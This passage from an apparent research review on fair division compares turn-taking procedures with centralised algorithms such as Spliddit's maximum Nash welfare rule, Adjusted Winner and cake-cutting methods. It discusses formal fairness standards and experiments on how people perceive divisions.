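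Payoffs may also have mattered more than they were meant to. A student who guessed that four out of four responders would accept might have been only 80% sure of it. By a rough calculation, paying the 5 units was worthwhile if a proposer thought the preferred game raised the chance of acceptance by more than 10 percentage points. The dictator game removes the risk of rejection, so caution could explain why many proposers liked it. Caution is a weaker explanation for the yes-no game, where proposers as a whole were slightly less confident of acceptance. It can't explain why responders would give up their veto, because they already knew they would accept.

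Other researchers have had trouble keeping payoffs out of such experiments. In a 2020 experiment by Sugden and Wang, two players competed for the highest card, and under the unfair rules one of them could replace cards more often. Afterwards, players could take winnings from each other, destroying part of what they took. Players took more after unfair rules than after fair ones, including those whom the unfair rules had helped.

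Sugden and Wang thought that people resent unequal opportunities regardless of their effect on results. In *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, Chlaß (2026) objects that if extra replacements improve a player's chance of winning, players may just resent having unequal chances of a prize, and if they don't, they are hardly opportunities. Chlaß also points out that the taking stage gave the loser of the card game more options than the winner. The objection about chances is strong, and it leaves the experiment as possible evidence that people want equal chances, much as Bolton and colleagues found, but not that they care about the rules for their own sake.

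The study by Chlaß and colleagues is better evidence of a preference that has nothing to do with voice, respect or payoffs, but the preference looks weak. Nearly four in five of the 140 students would not pay 15 cents, a twentieth of what they expected to earn, to choose the game. The preference was also not mainly a wish for more control, since 26 of the 30 who would pay chose a game that gave the responder less power than the ultimatum game did, and 8 of those 26 were responders themselves. If friends would rather take turns than type points into a website, it may be because taking turns is simple and everyone can see how it works, not because they want more control over the result.

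## How centralised and distributed algorithms divide goods

Taking turns and using a program often produce different divisions of the same items, so people who say that taking turns is fairer may be judging the procedure, or they may just prefer what they got. Computer scientists and economists have worked out which standards of fairness each method meets, and under what assumptions.

### Values and standards

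Most of this research assumes that values are additive, meaning that each person gives every item a number and a set of items is worth the sum of its numbers. In Hosseini's example, person 1 values item A at 6 and item C at 10, so the pair is worth 16. The assumption fails for items that can substitute for each other, since a second sofa is worth little to someone with room for one. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues accept it in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2019) because asking people about combinations is often impractical, as when thirty pieces of furniture have more than a billion possible combinations.

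Let vi(S) be the value that person i puts on a set of items S, let Ai be the share that person i gets, and let n be the number of people. The main standards are:

- Envy-free: vi(Ai) ≥ vi(Aj) for every i and j, so nobody prefers another person's share to their own.
- Proportional: each person gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation.
- Envy-free up to one item (EF1): if person i envies person j, taking some single item out of j's share would end the envy.
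- Maximin share: each person gets at least as much as they could secure by sorting the items into n piles and then receiving the pile they like least.
- Pareto optimal: no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

With additive values, every envy-free division is also proportional. But no method can guarantee either property when the items can't be split. If two people want a bicycle and there is nothing else to divide, one of them gets nothing. Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) is always achievable but can be very weak. If one sister gets a house and a teaspoon and the other gets a teaspoon, the division is EF1, because taking away the house would end the envy.

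These standards never compare one person's points with another's. Hosseini notes that person 1, who envies nobody, might still think the division is unfair to the others.

When the three people take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 and person 1 starts with C, they value their own shares at 16, 8 and 11. Person 2 values person 1's share (A and C) at 16 and their own (D) at 8, but would value A alone at only 7. Person 3 values person 1's share at 13 and their own (B) at 11, but would value A alone at only 1. Removing C ends the envy of both, so the division is EF1. It isn't proportional, because person 2 values all the goods at 30 and gets a share worth 8, which is less than a third.

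If persons 1 and 2 swap C and D, the shares are worth 16, 9 and 11. This division is also EF1, and it is Pareto optimal. Person 1 needs two items to reach 16, which leaves one each for the others. C is the only single item worth at least 9 to person 2, and once C is taken, only B is worth at least 11 to person 3.

Taking turns also produces this division if person 1 picks D first, so Hosseini's example can't show whether people care more about a fair procedure or a better outcome.

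### Computing a division from reported numbers

Spliddit is a free website that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University launched in November 2014. Each user spreads 1,000 points over the items, and a program computes who gets what. Goldman and Procaccia (2014) describe the original rule in *Spliddit*. The program looked first for an envy-free division, then for a proportional one if none existed, and otherwise for one that gave everyone as much of their maximin share as possible. Among the divisions that met the highest available standard, it chose the one worth the most points in total to the users.

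In January 2016 a user reported a puzzling result. He and his three brothers were dividing more than 30 pieces of furniture, and he had tested the program with three people who each put 200 points on each of five items. It gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. Caragiannis and colleagues explain why. Five equal items can't be divided among three people without envy, and somebody will always get less than a third. The maximin share is 200 points, because one of any three piles has at most one item, so a 3–1–1 split gives everyone at least that much. The total is 1,000 points however the items are split, so maximising the total doesn't favour 2–2–1 over 3–1–1.

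In May 2016 Spliddit switched to maximum Nash welfare, which chooses the division with the greatest product of the values people place on their own shares. In the brothers' test case, a 2–2–1 split has a product of 400 × 400 × 200, or 32 million, and a 3–1–1 split has 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million. The product is a compromise between the sum of the values, which doesn't depend on how equal they are, and the lowest value, which depends only on the worst-off person.

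Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this rule always gives a division that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal if values are additive. Pareto optimality is easy to see, because if someone could gain without anyone losing, the product would rise. (They deal separately with the rare case in which somebody has to end up with nothing of value.)

For EF1, suppose that person i would envy person j even after j lost any one item. Among j's items that i wants, let g be the one with the lowest ratio vj(g)/vi(g), which costs j least for each point that i gains. Moving g from j to i multiplies the product by

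[1 − vj(g)/vj(Aj)] × [1 + vi(g)/vi(Ai)]

and some algebra shows that this is greater than 1 if

[vj(g)/vi(g)] × [vi(Ai) + vi(g)] < vj(Aj).

The first bracket is at most vj(Aj)/vi(Aj), because no item in j's share has a lower ratio than g. The second is less than vi(Aj), because i would still envy j if g were removed from j's share. The two limits multiply to vj(Aj), so the inequality holds and moving g raises the product. The original division therefore can't have had the greatest product.

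The paper calls the rule "arguably, the ultimate solution" for dividing items that people can't split. *Fair Division* (2020), a survey of the field, considers that a little strong, because finding the greatest product is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem. In practice, the program that Caragiannis and colleagues wrote handled 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds. A more serious objection is that the rule can pass over an envy-free division. It does so with the four items:

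| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Values | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, starting with C | A, C | D | B | 16, 8, 11 | 1,408 |
| Turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, starting with D | A, D | C | B | 16, 9, 11 | 1,584 |
| Spliddit's 2014 rule | D | A, B | C | 10, 13, 12 | 1,560 |
| Spliddit's 2016 rule | D | A, C | B | 10, 16, 11 | 1,760 |

All four divisions are EF1, and both of Spliddit's are proportional, but only the 2014 rule leaves nobody envious. Under the 2016 rule, persons 1 and 3 envy person 2. *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) raises a similar objection to a case with two people and three items, where the division with the greatest product gives two items to the person who already has the most contested one.

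The table also shows a problem with comparing turn-taking and Spliddit. Switching to Spliddit would raise person 2's share from 8 or 9 points to 16, so person 2 might call it fairer whatever they thought of the procedure.

Spliddit's designers chose to explain its guarantees to users rather than its algorithm, which they thought would be much harder to explain. Users can therefore learn that a division is EF1 without knowing how the program found it. People who take turns, by contrast, know exactly how they reached the division but probably not which standards it meets.

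Adjusted Winner is an older method for two people, by the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor. According to NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, each person secretly spreads 100 points over the items, and a mediator or a computer works out the division. Suppose Nora and Sam are dividing an inheritance:

| | Piano | Car | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Sam | 20 | 50 | 30 |

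Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points, so Nora has 60 points and Sam has 80. Items then move from Sam to Nora until their totals are equal, starting with the item for which the ratio of Sam's points to Nora's is closest to 1. This is the savings, to which Sam gave 30 points and Nora gave 20. If Nora gets 40% of the savings, both have 68 points.

The result is envy-free and Pareto optimal, and both people get the same number of points. But this depends on honest reports. If Nora found out Sam's numbers and reported 40, 20 and 40, she would get the piano and about 57% of the savings, worth about 71 points to her, while Sam would fall to about 63.

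Adjusted Winner also nearly always has to split an item, which works for savings but not for a piano. Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2026) designed a version that splits only money, and applied it to the property in a real divorce. In their simulations, this version could often avoid envy and give both people equal points without splitting anything else, especially when money was a large part of the total.

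### Cutting and choosing

Cut and choose divides something that can be cut anywhere, such as a cake or a piece of land, between two people. One person cuts it into two pieces that they value equally, and the other takes the piece they prefer. The cutter gets half by their own valuation whichever piece the other person takes, and the chooser gets at least half by theirs. With only two people, that is enough to prevent envy. Neither has to trust the other or reveal numerical valuations.

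Cut-and-choose may not give a Pareto optimal result. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Nora likes both equally, and Sam likes only chocolate. If Nora cuts each flavour in half, Sam gets half the chocolate. Giving Sam all the chocolate and Nora all the vanilla would be better for Sam and no worse for Nora. If Nora knows what Sam likes, she can get more for herself by putting slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Sam takes the piece with more chocolate, and Nora gets nearly three quarters of the cake.

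With three people, it isn't enough for one to cut three equal pieces and the others to choose in turn, because the second person to choose may find their favourite gone. The mathematicians John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a solution around 1960. Suppose Iris joins Nora and Sam:

1. Nora cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Sam trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite, and puts the trimmings aside. If he values the pieces at 14, 10 and 6, he cuts off 4 points' worth. If two pieces already tie for best, he trims nothing.
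3. Iris takes a piece, then Sam, then Nora. Sam has to take the trimmed piece if Iris left it.
4. Suppose Iris has the trimmed piece. Sam cuts the trimmings into three parts that he values equally, and Iris picks first, then Nora, then Sam. If Sam has the trimmed piece, he and Iris swap roles.

After step 3, Iris has her favourite piece, Sam has one of his two joint favourites, and Nora has an untrimmed piece, so nobody envies anybody. In step 4, Iris picks first and Sam values the three parts equally, so neither of them envies anyone. Nora picks before Sam, so she doesn't envy him. She picks after Iris, but even if Iris got all the trimmings, Iris would only have restored a piece that Nora valued the same as her own. The procedure takes at most five cuts, and anyone who follows their own steps will envy nobody, whatever the others do.

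The Selfridge–Conway procedure is as distributed as taking turns, but most people would need written instructions to carry it out. If people like taking turns because it is simple, they may not like other distributed methods.

### What taking turns guarantees

Round robin always gives an EF1 division if values are additive and everyone picks the item they most want from what is left. For any person, we can divide the picks into phases that each begin with that person's turn. They pick first in each phase, so they like their own item at least as much as anything the others take in it. Only items picked before their first turn can make them envious, and each of the others has at most one of those. Person 2 therefore envies person 1 only because of C.

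The division may not be Pareto optimal, because people get nearly equal numbers of items even when a different split would suit everyone better. Suppose Nora and Sam take turns, with Nora first:

| | Painting | Lamp | Rug | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sam | 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Nora takes the painting, Sam the lamp, Nora the rug and Sam the clock, so Nora gets 16 points and Sam gets 7. If Sam had the painting and Nora had everything else, each would get 20 points.

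This would be a better test than the four items, because nobody is indifferent between two items, so taking turns in that order leads to only one division. Its weakness is that people may call a 2–2 split fairer than a 3–1 split just because the numbers of items are equal. Swapping single items would keep the numbers the same, but it can't improve on round robin for everyone unless somebody is indifferent between items. *Who Picks First?* (Chernulich and Yenmez, 2026) proves more generally that when nobody has ties, any improvement on a division by turns depends on how much more people want one item than another, which their rankings don't show.

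Round robin can also reward strategy. Someone who knows that nobody else wants the rug can leave it for later and take a contested item now. Students at Harvard Business School did this so much when they took turns choosing courses that they ended up with courses that suited them noticeably less well.

### Who should pick first

Round robin is one way to order the turns. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025), in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*, show that an order guarantees EF1 exactly when nobody is ever more than one turn ahead of anybody else. They compare these orders by the fraction of their maximin share that everyone is guaranteed.

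Among picking orders that give each person one turn per round, none has a worse guarantee than round robin. With three people and seven items, there are 18 such orders once the first round is fixed. Six of them, including round robin, guarantee only a third of the maximin share, and four guarantee half. The best orders compensate whoever went last in the first round, for example by letting that person go first in every later round. Reversing the order each round guarantees no more than round robin when there are enough items, even though it sounds fair.

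For three people and four items, their theorem implies that the order 1, 2, 3, 3 guarantees everyone their full maximin share, while 1, 2, 3, 1 guarantees only half. These are worst-case guarantees. In Hosseini's example, even the division worth 16, 8 and 11 gives everyone their maximin share, though person 2 gets exactly their share.

Chernulich and Yenmez object to the picking order 1, 2, 3, 1 because person 1 picks first and also gets the extra item. They propose that people who will get fewer items pick first in every round, and that people who will get the same number reverse their order each round. If Alice, Bob and Carol share tickets to seven games and Carol gets the extra ticket, the order is Alice, Bob, Carol, then Bob, Alice, Carol, then Carol. If all three rank the games the same way, Alice gets her first and fifth choices, Bob his second and fourth, and Carol her third, sixth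 and seventh.

This can compensate people too much. If two fans share 19 games with evenly spaced values, the fan with nine games picks first every round and gets 99 points, while the fan with ten gets 91. If the fan with nine games picks first and the order then reverses each round, both get 95. Chernulich and Yenmez accept the imbalance because their rule uses only rankings and nobody had a claim to the extra game.

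With four items, the proposal has the last person pick twice in a row. If a lottery produces the order 3, 1, 2, 2, person 3 takes C, person 1 takes D, and person 2 takes A and B. This is the envy-free division that Spliddit's 2014 rule would have chosen. A less lucky draw, 3, 2, 1, 1, leaves person 2 with D again. The order 2, 1, 3, 2 leads to the division that Spliddit's 2016 rule chooses. So all four divisions in the table can come from people taking turns in some order.

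Chernulich and Yenmez also have a rule for ties, which favours the next picker who has a preference. Person 1 is indifferent between C and D and person 2 prefers C, so person 1 gets D and the result is worth 16, 9 and 11. This removes the flaw in the division that starts with C, but someone has to collect everybody's rankings before the first pick, much as Spliddit collects points. Friends in the same room could get the same result if person 1 asked whether anyone else had a preference.

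### Food banks and mutual aid

Many real divisions are partly local and partly central. *Decentralized Fair Division* (Miller, Advani and colleagues, 2024) compares a central planner with a mutual-aid network, in which neighbours pass on food or medicine after a disaster. The planner chooses the allocation with the greatest product of people's values for the goods, but doesn't know how well off each person already is. The neighbours, who do know, meet in small random groups and give each good to whoever values it most relative to what they already have.

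The network does better when the goods are small compared with what people already have. If everyone values their existing resources at least five times as much as all the goods together, the network achieves at least 90% of the best possible score. The score is the sum of the logarithms of people's total values. The planner does better when the goods are large, because the neighbours consider one good at a time and may give everything to someone who is only slightly poorer than the rest. In some cases, the best method is to start with the planner's division and let people pass goods on for a while, but stop before they finish.

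The network's advantage comes from what the neighbours know, and the model assumes that they are generous enough to give things away. A planner with the same information could copy every exchange. People may be right to trust a local division more than a central one, but mainly because it uses the neighbours' knowledge rather than because the neighbours carry out the steps.

A charity that supplies food banks decides what each one gets, and each food bank then decides what each of its families gets. In *Delegated Fair Division*, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and colleagues (2026) ask when such a two-stage division can be EF1 both among the food banks and among all the families. They find methods only for special cases, such as when all the families at each food bank rank the goods in the same order. In one version of the problem, such a division may not exist even if each family values every good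 at one of just two levels. The task is easier if families compare themselves only with others at the same food bank, and they may have no way of knowing what families elsewhere received.

### What "distributed" combines

A computer can also run round robin, using people's reported values to give each person in turn their favourite remaining item. The result is the same as if they had picked for themselves, provided they would have followed those values and broken ties in the same way. A centralised method does not need a computer. A mediator can run Adjusted Winner by hand, and three friends dividing four items could find the greatest product by checking all 81 possible allocations.

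"Distributed" therefore combines several features that a researcher could vary separately:

| Version | Who chooses the items | Who works out the result | What people see of the others | Chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in one room | Each person | Nobody needs to | Every pick | Only if the others agree to go back |
| Turns on separate phones | Each person | Nobody needs to | Only which items are gone | None |
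| Round robin by program | The program, from reported values | The program | Whatever it displays | None |
| Greatest product by program | The program, from reported values | The program | Whatever it displays | None |
| Greatest product with a veto | The program, subject to approval | The program | Whatever it displays | Anyone can refuse |

If people rate taking turns in one room as fairer than having a program choose the division with the greatest product, they may like choosing for themselves, watching the others choose or avoiding a computer, or they may just have received better items. Comparing turns in one room with turns on separate phones would show how much seeing the others matters. Adding a veto to the program would show how much being able to block a result matters. Taking turns doesn't normally allow this, so once person 1 has taken C, person 2 can complain but can't undo the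 choice.

Hosseini asks whether, and to what extent, "distributed fair algorithms are perceived to be fairer compared ...". The question appears in a discussion of agency, alongside studies in which participants could adjust a proposed allocation or discuss it as a group. People can object to or revise a division in these ways with either kind of algorithm. Hosseini also asks whether people find an envy-free division from a centralised algorithm fairer than a fair procedure with a weaker guarantee, such as proportionality. This comparison involves a trade-off because both the procedure and the outcome change.

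The most direct test of the question about distributed algorithms would compare people taking turns in one room with a program running round robin, using the same order and the same items. But people who pick in person can change their minds, make mistakes or pick strategically, and then the two groups no longer have the same shares. A researcher could let one group take turns first, then match each member with someone in a second group who values the items the same way, receives the same ones and is told that a program chose them. The program would have to follow a rule that produces those shares, or the researcher would be lying to participants about the procedure.

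## Experiments in which people carry out the division themselves

Researchers can test whether taking part makes a division seem fairer by having people rate a split on paper, carry out a procedure that leads to it, and then rate it again. The items are the same both times, so the procedure is a likely cause of any change in the rating. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin (2011), in *The Simpler, the Better*, tried this with 39 pairs of students in Montreal.

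### Rating the same split twice

Each pair divided six $10 gift certificates from shops both students had said they liked. Each student rated all 64 possible splits for fairness and satisfaction on scales from 0 to 100. The pairs then used seven procedures in random order and rated the resulting split after each one. The results decided which certificates they took home.

The students made the choices themselves in three of the procedures: strict alternation (taking turns), balanced alternation (taking turns in an order that compensates whoever went second) and cut and choose, in which one student sorted the certificates into two piles. In the other four, the students reported their preferences and a computer worked out the result: Adjusted Winner, Adjusted Knaster, the Compensation Procedure and the Price Procedure.

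Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin expected the four computed procedures to do best because all four are meant to produce a split that is envy-free and Pareto optimal. They classed taking turns as meeting no standard of fairness, but Celine and colleagues note that it guarantees EF1.

Students rated the splits from strict alternation fairest on average, but they had already rated those splits highly on paper, and taking turns did not make them seem fairer. Adjusted Knaster and the Compensation Procedure did make their splits seem fairer, though still less fair on average than those from strict alternation. Satisfaction rose by similar amounts after all seven procedures.

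Roommates who want a division that both of them consider fair have a good reason to take turns, because turns tend to produce splits that people like. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that people think better of a split because they picked the items themselves. A program that simulated the turns would have produced the same splits, and the only procedures that improved people's opinion of a split's fairness were carried out by a computer.

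The students also had to take turns silently at computers, and those paired with a stranger believed the stranger was in another room. Friends and strangers gave similar ratings, which is less surprising when nobody can talk. Taking turns face to face might add something that is missing on a screen.

### Why the computed splits gained

The gains for the computed procedures may have come from money. Adjusted Knaster gives each item to whoever wants it more, and whoever does better then pays the other. Suppose Nora and Sam each spread 100 points over the six certificates:

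| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 35 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sam | 5 | 5 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Nora gets the first two certificates, worth 60 points to her, and Sam gets the other four, worth 90 to him. Sam then pays Nora the equivalent of 15 points, half the difference. Nora saw only the certificates when she first rated this split on paper, but she may have counted the payment too when she rated it again. The Compensation Procedure, to judge by its name, also uses payments. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin do not say whether students were supposed to count them. If students did, they were rating a better outcome the second time, and the gain in their ratings is weak evidence about the effect of the procedure.

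Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. If someone happens to rate a split unusually low, their next rating of it will probably be higher even if nothing has happened in between. Such ratings do fluctuate. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Fair-Division Algorithms*, Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin (2009) had four people, including themselves, rate hundreds of ways to share ten foods, with many repeats. The standard deviation of a person's satisfaction ratings for the same split ranged from 0.06 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

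Regression to the mean is mainly a problem when researchers select things because they scored badly. In the certificate experiment, the procedures selected splits based on the students' preferences, not their ratings, so accidental highs and lows should roughly cancel out across 78 students. The greater room for low-rated splits to rise can't be the whole explanation either, because Adjusted Winner and the Price Procedure also produced poorly rated splits, and using those procedures did not make the splits seem fairer. The splits from taking turns also had room to rise, since each pair had rated some other splits higher.

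The payments therefore seem a better explanation than regression to the mean, though nobody has tested this. The statistics also need some caution, because the published tests imply 88 participants when only 78 people took part, and the paper says in one place that strict alternation produced the fairest splits and in another that cut and choose did. The ranking of the simple procedures therefore looks unreliable, though the difference between them and the computed ones looks solid enough.

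The general rise in satisfaction is even harder to interpret, because no group of students rated the splits twice without using a procedure. When students rated the splits on paper, they had just seen every possible split, including one that gave them all six certificates. Three certificates may seem disappointing next to six, but quite acceptable at the end of a real division. Alternatively, people may like a result more when they have helped to produce it. Hosseini mentions this possibility as the IKEA effect, named after the furniture that customers assemble themselves. If this explains the rise, spreading points over six certificates was enough to cause the effect, and students did not have to pick anything.

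### Three certificates each

Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin noticed that most of the best-rated splits gave each student three certificates. They then used a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several features predicts a rating when the others stay the same:

| Feature of the split | Fairness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Close to an equal number of items | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Envy-free | 0.03 | −0.05 |
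| Equal points for both people | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Pareto optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Receiving an equal number of items predicted both ratings, and envy-freeness predicted neither. Pareto optimal splits seemed less fair. The effect of equal numbers probably explains why taking turns did so well, since two people who take turns picking from six items always end up with three each. The computed procedures can easily give one person four items and the other two, as they would for Nora and Sam.

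However, every certificate had a face value of $10, so three each also meant $30 each. The students may have been counting dollars rather than items. A person who gets a lamp, a rug and a clock while a roommate gets a sofa, a bed and a desk probably won't think the split is fair just because both have three things.

The results also don't rule out that people care about envy. The researchers used students' points to work out which splits were envy-free, and points may be a poor guide to what people want. In the earlier study with ten foods, the points explained 48%, 29% and 47% of the variation in three people's satisfaction with the splits, but only 1% of the fourth person's. The foods included salmon and fresh dill, which may be worth more together than apart. A split that is envy-free according to the points could therefore still leave someone envious.

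A centralised program has the same problem. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin simulated Adjusted Winner with reports that fluctuated as much as the ratings had. Of the resulting divisions, 95% were still envy-free, but only 39% were Pareto optimal and only 8% gave both people equal points. People taking turns can also make mistakes, but they only have to decide which remaining item to take next.

### Cutting cakes against a computer

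Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, studied procedures that require more of people than picking an item. Their participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Essex, divided eight "cakes", which were lines on a screen. Only some stretches of each line were worth points. A whole cake was worth 120 points, or £12 if the computer drew that round for payment. The other players were programs that always cut honestly, though participants did not know this. Participants divided each cake seven times and saw after each round what every piece was worth to them.

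Besides ordinary cut and choose, in which the participant always did the cutting, and the Selfridge–Conway procedure, they used:

- Cut in the middle: both players mark where they would halve the cake, and the computer cuts midway between the marks.
- Last diminisher: one player marks off a piece, the others can trim it in turn, and the last to trim it takes it and leaves.
- Leftmost leaves (a version of the Dubins–Spanier procedure): everyone marks a fair share from the left end, and whoever marks the smallest takes it and leaves.
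- Even–Paz: everyone marks the middle of the cake, and the marks sort the players into two groups, each of which shares one part.

Cut and choose, cut in the middle and Selfridge–Conway are envy-free if everyone cuts honestly. The other procedures are only proportional. A player who leaves early with a third of the cake has a proportional share, but may envy one of the remaining two if they divide the rest very unevenly.

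At the end, 131 participants rated four of the procedures:

| Procedure | Players | Rated it fair or very fair | Rounds in which the participant envied someone | Average points in the first five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and choose | 2 | 82% | 7% | 77 |
| Cut in the middle | 2 | 88% | 18% | 84 |
| Last diminisher | 3 or 4 | 47% | 49% or 55% | 40 or 41 |
| Leftmost leaves | 3 or 4 | 43% | 64% or 77% | 48 or 23 |
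| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | not asked | 29% | 44 |
| Even–Paz | 4 | not asked | 93% | 27 |

Hosseini concludes from this experiment that people, all else being equal, can recognise and prefer procedures with stronger guarantees. But the procedures that participants rated differed in much more than their guarantees. Both of the highly rated ones had two players, while the others had three or four, and with two players every proportional division is also envy-free. Participants also got much more of the cake when they had only one opponent, and people tend to think well of a procedure when they have done well under it.

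Selfridge–Conway allows a better comparison because it has three players. Among the procedures they considered fairest, 36 participants included Selfridge–Conway, 11 included leftmost leaves and 4 included last diminisher. They had earned slightly less from Selfridge–Conway than from leftmost leaves with three players, so they were not just choosing the procedure that paid best. However, the researchers had called Selfridge–Conway "Super Fair" on the screen. They admit that the name encouraged people to rank it highly, but argue that participants were mainly responding to the results. Some of the comments support this, including one from a participant who chose it because there was little difference between what the players got.

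This suggests that people can consider a procedure fair without finding it simple. Kyropoulou and colleagues also mention a real case, which John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser described in 1990, in which people divided silver heirlooms by a decentralised method based on an auction. Most of them did not fully understand the method, but they regarded it as equitable.

People who carry out the steps themselves can also act against their own interests. In cut and choose, a participant who has cut at one point and seen which piece the opponent takes can rule out many other cuts. Participants could have ruled out about 39% of their later cuts this way, and only 32 of 133 people never made such a mistake. A program that took their preferences as input and cut for them would have avoided these mistakes, though participants who experimented with dishonest cuts often gained by doing so.

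### Wanting to bargain instead

Kyropoulou and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have preferred to bargain directly with the other players. Of those who answered, 48% said yes, 29% preferred one of the procedures and 23% had no preference.

The researchers call all their cake-cutting procedures "centralised", in contrast to "decentralised" bargaining, although cut and choose would usually count as distributed. In cut and choose, the person who cuts the cake decides where to cut but can't ask for a bit more afterwards. The answers therefore suggest that many people would like more freedom than even a distributed algorithm gives them. They do not show that people prefer distributed algorithms to programs that compute everything.

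That was roughly what participants said they wanted. One imagined telling an opponent who had the best deal to "let me at least have one big catch". Others thought talking would reveal what everybody wanted. Some added that bargaining would help only if the players could see each other's preferences.

Nobody in the experiment bargained, so participants were comparing procedures they had used with imagined bargaining in which the other side was reasonable.

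### Choosing a procedure in advance

In *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer described cut and choose and two computed methods, adjusted Knaster and proportional Knaster, to 119 people at the University of Konstanz. Each person falsely believed that a partner was sitting in the next room. Before using any of the procedures, participants spread 100 points over them to show which they wanted to use. Proportional Knaster also gives each item to whoever bids more points for it, but each person then pays the other person half the price of what they received. Adjusted Knaster was the first choice of 64 people, cut and choose of 30, and proportional Knaster of 14.

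A clear majority therefore preferred to let a formula work out the result rather than cut or choose for themselves. But they were choosing a procedure, not rating its fairness, and they may have expected to make more money from Adjusted Knaster. People who showed antisocial attitudes on a personality questionnaire were more likely than others to choose it over cut and choose, so fairness was probably not everyone's main concern. Tyler, Huo and Lind likewise found that people choosing a procedure beforehand focus on the outcome they expect.

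Schneider and Krämer had participants divide a pen, a lighter and a mug, along with some money. They showed participants their partner's bids and let many of them change their own bids or keep money they owed. Of the 18 people who could withhold a payment under the Adjusted Knaster procedure, 12 did. If participants had followed the rules, both sides would have received at least half the total value, measured in money, in 75% of the Adjusted Knaster cases that the researchers could check. In the actual divisions, this happened in 18%.

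Cut and choose did no better. The participants who cut knew what their partners wanted, and in every case at least one side got less than half. But cut and choose involves no payment that someone could agree to and then refuse to make. This is a practical advantage over methods that rely on payments when nobody enforces the result, though it does not show that people consider cut and choose fairer.

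### Dividing what people have earned together

The pens and mugs belonged to nobody, but people often have to divide something they produced together, and they may disagree about who deserves what. *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem* (Gantner and Kerschbamer, 2016) reports an experiment of this kind with more than 600 people. Participants took a general-knowledge quiz and then joined groups of three, whose scores determined the size of a pot. The members of each group had competed against different people, so their scores were hard to compare. In the groups with a pot of 36 points, the shares that partners considered fair for themselves added up to about 39.

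Gantner and Kerschbamer tested four rules for dividing the pot. All four compute the result from what people report:

| Rule | What each person reports | How the rule uses it | Share of the pot paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Nash demand | A claim for themselves | Fines everyone if the claims exceed the pot | 71–80% |
| Impartial division | How the other two should share | Combines the reports, so that nobody affects their own share | 98–99% |
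| Extended divide-the-dollar | A division among all three | Pays the least greedy first if the claims exceed the pot | 97–98% |
| Averaging | A division among all three | Gives each person the average of the three proposals | 100% |

Before they knew their payoffs, participants ranked the rules by how fair they were as procedures. Afterwards they ranked the resulting divisions. Impartial division and extended divide-the-dollar ranked highest both times. Averaging, which 144 people tried in extra sessions, did worse than these two, and modified Nash demand did worst.

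These rankings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge a procedure mainly by how much control it gives them. People considered impartial division fairer than averaging, even though it gives them no influence over their own share, while under averaging they get 1 more point for every 3 they add to their claim. This is probably because averaging rewards greed. About a quarter of participants claimed the whole pot, at the expense of partners who had proposed something reasonable. People seem willing to give up influence over their own share if everyone else has to give it up too.

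Control still seems to have mattered a little. Participants slightly favored extended divide-the-dollar, which lets people state a claim for themselves, over impartial division when they judged the procedures, but not when they judged the results. In the groups with the largest pot, the highest contributors clearly preferred the results of impartial division. Extended divide-the-dollar had tended to shortchange high contributors, so this may be another case of people judging by what they got.

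In a related study, Gantner and colleagues had groups bargain over the same kind of pot under three sets of rules. Groups wasted some of the money under all three, and even under the best rules they wasted more than with impartial division. The cake-cutting participants who would rather have bargained might therefore have wasted money by doing so, although a procedure that wastes money doesn't necessarily seem unfair.

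### Accepting a share and wanting to swap it

People's answers about a division also depend on how researchers ask. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people online a series of imaginary treasures that four pirates had divided. Each participant played one of the pirates. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others could keep it or swap it for another pirate's.

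People asked whether their share was acceptable did not reliably distinguish envy-free divisions from proportional ones. When they saw only their own share, they accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that were at most one item short of proportional, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who could swap shares were more likely to keep their own when the division was envy-free than when it was only proportional.

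This difference is nearly true by definition. In an envy-free division, nobody can gain by swapping, so anyone who only wants the most valuable treasure will keep their own. Participants seemed to think this way. They took 85% of the swaps that helped them and hurt the other pirate, or 72% when they could see what the treasures were worth to the others. A wish to swap is a good measure of envy, but someone can want another person's share and still accept that the division was fair. For example, person 2 might happily trade item D for person 1's A and C and still think that taking turns is fair.

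The swap test comes from an experiment with 360 people, reported in *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025). Participants played pirates who could earn a bonus by collecting valuable treasure. Some saw everything the other pirates had, in divisions that were envy-free up to one item (EF1) but often left someone envious. Others saw divisions in which nobody had a visible reason for envy, sometimes because one or two items were hidden. The second group swapped less, even when swapping would have got them more, because they couldn't see what they were missing.

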